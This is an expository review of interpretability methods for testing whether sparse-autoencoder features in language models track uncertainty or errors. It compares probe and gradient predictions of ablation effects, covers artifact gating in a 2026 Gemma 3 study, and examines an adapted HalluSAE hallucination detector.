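Almost any edit to the residual stream changes the output a little, so the researcher needs to know what an arbitrary edit of the same kind would do. The usual control is to edit randomly chosen features that are active on the same questions. These features should be active about as often as the candidate, and the edits should have the same norm.

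The length of an edit at one token is |τ − *a*| times the length of *d*. Suppose moving one unit in any direction changed the margin (the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one) by 0.02. Zeroing a candidate with an activation of 10 would then change the margin by 0.20, and zeroing a random feature with an activation of 2 would change it by 0.04. The candidate would look five times as influential only because its edit was five times as long.

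Random features do not control for topic, because they mostly concern other subjects or formatting. To control for topic, the researcher needs a second set of features that are active on the same subject but do not vary with entropy within it. If zeroing this second set changes the entropy as much as zeroing the candidate does, the effect probably comes from removing subject matter.

A feature that only makes the model less sure moves every margin towards zero. If it halves the differences between the logits, a margin of +2 on a correct answer becomes +1, and a margin of −2 on a wrong answer becomes −1. The average change is zero, and the model's top answer stays the same on both questions. A researcher who looks only at the average margin or the number of changed answers would miss the feature. Reporting the average change in margin separately for right and wrong answers avoids this.

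### Why correlations do not settle the effect

Intervening on thousands of features takes time, but Guo and colleagues prove that a feature's effect on the output cannot, in general, be inferred from its correlation with the output. Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, and the two questions in a data set have the states (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs of 2 and 6. The output could be twice the first coordinate, or it could be twice the first plus five times the second. Both rules fit the data, but raising the second coordinate by 1 changes the output by 0 under the first rule and by 5 under the second. Correlations, significance tests and probe weights are computed from the observed data, so they are the same under both rules.

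How much this matters depends on how much of the edit lies outside the directions in which the data vary. In the groups of prompts Guo and colleagues used for evaluation, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. These groups were very small, so the figure reflects their design, not a general property of language models.

A researcher who has the model's weights can get the missing information from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for a prompt. Let *H* be the activations at all tokens after the first, *F* the output and Δ the edit. The predicted effect, which Guo and colleagues call the intervention attribution, is the average over prompts of the edit multiplied by the gradient:

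$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

They compare it with ρ, the effect implied by a linear probe. To get ρ, they regress the output on how far the final token's vector points along the feature's direction, and multiply the slope by the average edit. The difference between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual, *s*, arises when the output is a curved function of the activations, so the slope across questions differs from the local sensitivity. The omitted-variable term, *c*, arises when other activations change along with the feature across questions but the edit doesn't change them. The edit-gradient covariance, *e*, arises when the edit is larger or smaller on questions where the model is more sensitive to it. The table shows a small example of each, based on Guo and colleagues' examples,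 and the actual effect of the edit.

| Term | Output and data | Edit | Probe | Gradient | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | *x*³, observed at −1 and 1 | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| *c* | *y*, where *x* and *y* are always equal | Add 1 to *x* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *e* | *x*²/4, observed at 0 and 2 | Set *x* to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

We should expect the omitted-variable term from a topic feature. Suppose *x* is a statistics feature and *y* is whatever makes the model do badly on statistics. Because *x* and *y* rise and fall together across questions, the probe predicts that changing *x* will change the output, but only *y* has any effect. In the last row, the probe happens to be right and the gradient is wrong, because the gradient is accurate only for small edits and setting an activation to zero can be a large edit.

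### How well gradients and probes predict ablations

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on four models, each with one SAE. They used eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving an antonym and adding two numbers, and measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and selected features with a statistical importance test.

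| Model | Ablations with the right sign: gradient | Ablations with the right sign: probe | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Share of the pooled coefficient from differences between groups (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% | 66% |

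Guo and colleagues counted the probe's predictions of no effect as errors, so its figures of 17–35%, though below the 50% expected from a coin toss, do not mean that it usually gets the direction wrong. The ablation removed each feature at every token after the first, but the probe read only the final token. Many features were never active there, so the probe predicted no effect for them.

The steering experiment edited only the final prompt token, so it gives a fairer comparison for features read at that token. Among 141 cases in which both the probe coefficient and the attribution clearly differed from zero, the two had opposite signs in 27, or 19%. Among features selected for their large probe coefficients, the signs were opposite in 22 of 80. The sign of the probe coefficient therefore usually matches the direction of the effect in this setting, but the coefficient greatly overstates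 the effect's size.

As noted earlier, differences between groups account for most of a pooled probe coefficient, and the last column of the table quantifies this. Here the groups are prompts from the same task that differ in answer and length, not in subject.

Gradients predicted the effects of small steering edits almost perfectly but were less accurate for larger ones. When the edit was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for at least 93% of features. At five times that size, the prediction was off by more than half its own value for most of the features from the importance test.

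One example shows that a feature with a strong statistical association can have a weak effect. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that ranked first in the importance test raised this to 0.353, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

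None of these results concerns entropy, but the method carries over. The sensitivity of answer entropy *H* to the logit of option *k* is:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\ln p_k + H)$$

In the invented question about Australia's capital, Sydney has a probability of 0.94 and the entropy is 0.29, so the entropy's sensitivity to Sydney's logit is about −0.22. Raising that logit by 0.1 would lower the entropy by about 0.02. Backpropagating from the entropy would give a predicted effect for every feature on every question. A researcher could average these effects within each subject and then run real ablations on the most promising features.

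### Eight data sets and two Gemma models

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied both predicting errors and changing features. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B, with Gemma Scope 2 SAEs at two layers of each. The questions came from eight data sets covering everyday reasoning, popular misconceptions, medicine, science and fact-checking: CommonSenseQA, TruthfulQA, HaluEval, Wiki-FACTOR, Med-HALT, MMLU, SciQ and FEVER. Each question appeared in three prompt templates and several answer orders, which produced about 1.47 million prompts.

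These models were usually confident when they were wrong. The 1B model answered 56.2% of test prompts wrongly on average across the data sets. On 52.0% of all prompts, it was wrong and gave its preferred wrong option a probability of at least 0.70. More than nine in ten of its errors were therefore confident, and the same was true of the 4B model. This means that a feature that predicts errors in these models mostly predicts confident ones.

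Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained classifiers on up to 1,000 features at a time, taking each feature's maximum activation over a set of tokens. They also predicted entropy with linear regression. In the table, R² is the share of the variance in entropy that the regression explains on test questions. A negative value means the regression did worse than always predicting the average entropy.

| Tokens read | AUROC for wrong answers (mean) | R² for entropy (median) |
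|---|---|---|
| Final prompt token | 0.715 | 0.285 |
| Answer options | 0.662 | 0.054 |
| Question | 0.569 | −0.066 |

The question's own tokens contain most of the information about its topic. If topic explained most of the errors, features read from those tokens should do nearly as well as features read at the final token, but their AUROC was only 0.569. This is some evidence that topic alone doesn't explain the final-token features as a group. The gap was smaller on MMLU, the only one of the eight benchmarks that covers a wide range of academic subjects, with an AUROC of 0.574 at the question tokens and 0.665 at the final token.

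The comparison is uneven, though, because the question comes before the options. Features on the question's tokens are therefore the same for every answer order, even when the model's answer changes with the order. Features at the final token can also reflect the template and the position of the right answer. The extra 0.146 in AUROC is therefore not all due to uncertainty, and it isn't evidence about any single feature.

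### Four artifact scores

To remove features that only track the format or subject of a prompt, Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave each feature four scores. Most of them use eta-squared, the share of the variance in a feature's activation that lies between categories:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar A_c - \bar A)^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2}$$

Here *A*ᵢ is the activation on prompt *i*, *n* with subscript *c* is the number of prompts in category *c*, and the barred *A* with subscript *c* is the average activation in that category. In the earlier two-subject example, eta-squared for subject is 1 for the statistics feature and about 0.03 for the uncertainty feature.

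| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Option letter | Eta-squared for the letter of the correct answer, after subtracting the average for the same question and template |
| Prompt | Eta-squared for the template, after subtracting the average for the same question and answer order |
| Answer order | The share of variance that remains among prompts with the same question and template |
| Topic and text | The strongest association with the question's category, the length of the text, the similarity of the answers or the words used |

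They converted each of a feature's four scores into a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, meaning the same data set, model, layer, SAE size, way of answering and set of tokens. The feature's artifact risk is the highest of these percentiles. A feature passed the gate only if its artifact risk was at most 0.80 in every setting where it had helped to predict the model's behaviour.

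A feature that tracks uncertainty could easily fail the gate. Changing the order of the options often changes how sure a model is, so the feature should respond to the order too. It should also be somewhat more active in hard subjects, which raises its topic score. The gate can also let topic features through, because it uses percentiles, which only compare features with each other. If most features in a setting followed the subject of the question, those in the middle of the ranking would pass.

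Of 81,304 candidates from the question, the options, the final token and the model's written reasoning, 2,205 passed the gate and several other requirements, such as evidence from at least two data sets. Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept the best 300. They then applied direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a feature would favour the correct letter over the strongest wrong one if its direction went straight to the output:

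$$C = a\,d^\top(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here *u* is the direction in the model's output weights that raises the logit of a letter. They kept 55 features with large values, most of them chosen because they consistently favoured the correct or the wrong answer. This step is better suited to finding causes of error than to finding uncertainty, because a feature that makes the model less sure of whatever it prefers would not consistently favour either answer. After all the filtering, 26 of the 55 still had a tag for a possible artifact or a semantic pattern.

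### What happened to the answers

Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed one feature at a time, on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They tried zero ablation, mean ablation, and steering with λ at 1, 2 and 4. The table combines the five edits and shows the absolute change in margin.

| Tokens edited | Features | Interventions | Average change in margin | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
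|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Final token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |

Across the three positions, only 122 of 43,780 interventions on selected features (0.28%) changed the answer. Of these, 37 corrected a wrong answer, 45 made a right answer wrong, and 40 replaced one wrong answer with another. The 37 corrections came from only 15 combinations of feature and prompt, because several edits of the same feature often had the same result.

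At the final token, changing the selected features had a smaller effect than changing random ones. Across the question and options together, the selected features changed the margin more than random ones did (0.187 versus 0.146) and corrected more of the wrong answers (0.189% versus 0.058%). According to the bootstrap intervals, both differences were too large to be explained by the choice of features.

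The random features were active in the same runs, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not match them individually on frequency or size of edit. When they adjusted for edit size and other differences, the gap in the margin for question and options together fell from 0.041 to 0.021 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.048). A clear difference remained only for the options, at 0.049. The selected features therefore have a small advantage, part of which may come from how the researchers made the edits.

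The direction of the effect was also inconsistent, and was no more stable across templates and answer orders for selected features than for random ones. Only 51.8% of the question and option effects grew steadily with steering strength. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features influence the competition between answers in a particular context and are not a general mechanism of error.

Mixed changes in the margin and few changes in the top answer don't count for or against an uncertainty feature. Making the model less sure would lower the margin on questions it gets right and raise it on questions it gets wrong, and would rarely change the top answer. The published results cover margins, answer changes and the probability of the right answer. To separate uncertainty from topic, a researcher would also need the change in entropy for each subject.

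### The adapted HalluSAE detector

*HalluSAE* (2026) makes much stronger claims for its features. It presents a detector of false answers for Gemma-2-9B, built on Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,072 features per layer. The method first measures how far the features on false answers are from their average on true ones. This distance grows sharply between layers 23 and 35. Direct logit attribution then picks the 100 features in those layers that most raise the wrong answer's logit relative to the right one's, and a sparse logistic regression combines them.

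The reported AUROC is 0.929 on HaluEval, the source of the training data, and 0.804 on TriviaQA. The best of eight other methods reached 0.844 and 0.789, so the advantage over it shrinks from 0.085 to 0.015 on new data. Randomly chosen features scored from about 0.62 to 0.68 on TriviaQA, depending on the experiment, so it is hard to tell how much selecting features helps.

*HalluSAE* describes the selected features as causing false answers, but its evidence is logit attribution and the detector's accuracy. It mentions interventions on the features only as a promising direction for later work. Its example features also seem closely tied to content. One is active when the model wrongly answers "1993", and another when it confuses Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. Such features could identify mistakes about particular years or scientists without tracking how sure the model is.

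Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to their own experiment and checked its features against the four artifact scores. Unlike the original, their version uses the smaller Gemma 3 models, multiple-choice questions and the final prompt token. It also takes the 100 features from two fixed layers instead of searching for the layers where the distance grows. The results are therefore a test of this kind of feature selection, not a replication of the original detector.

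The adapted detector predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for sets of 100 random active features, so almost any 100 active features would do nearly as well. Either information about errors is spread over many features, or many features reflect the kind of question. Telling which would require a baseline that uses only the question's topic.

The classifiers gave non-zero weight to 711 features, and 679 of these (95.5%) exceeded the 0.80 gate in every setting where the method selected them. This figure is easy to misread as the share of topic features. Even a typical feature has a good chance of failing, because it fails if any of its four percentiles is above 0.80. If the scores were independent, the chance of failing in one setting would be:

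$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

The comparable figure for the detector, counting each feature once per setting, is 98.9% (2,987 of 3,020 cases above the gate). This is well above 59%, and also above 80%, the highest rate possible for randomly chosen features however the four scores are related. The detector's features were more closely tied to these artifacts than most features were.

But topic and text make up only one of the four scores, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues do not report how many features failed because of it. A feature that tracked the order of the answers would fail, as would one that tracked statistics. How often a feature is active may also matter. The median feature from the adapted detector was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected and random features tested at the final token. A feature that is almost always zero can't correlate strongly with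 the length or topic of a text, so common features probably rank higher on some of the scores. Computing percentiles among features of similar frequency, and reporting each score separately, would give a better estimate of how many are topic features.

How often a feature is active also complicates the intervention results. Steering the detector's features changed the margin by 1.760 on average, more than seven times as much as steering random features at the same token. But it did not clearly correct more wrong answers (0.332%, compared with 0.347% for random features). Nourbakhsh and colleagues set the strength of steering in standard deviations, so common features received much larger edits. If two features have the same activation when active, but one is active on 58% of prompts and the other on 0.13%, the edit to the more common one is almost 14 times as large. This difference in edit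 size alone could account for much of the difference in the margin.
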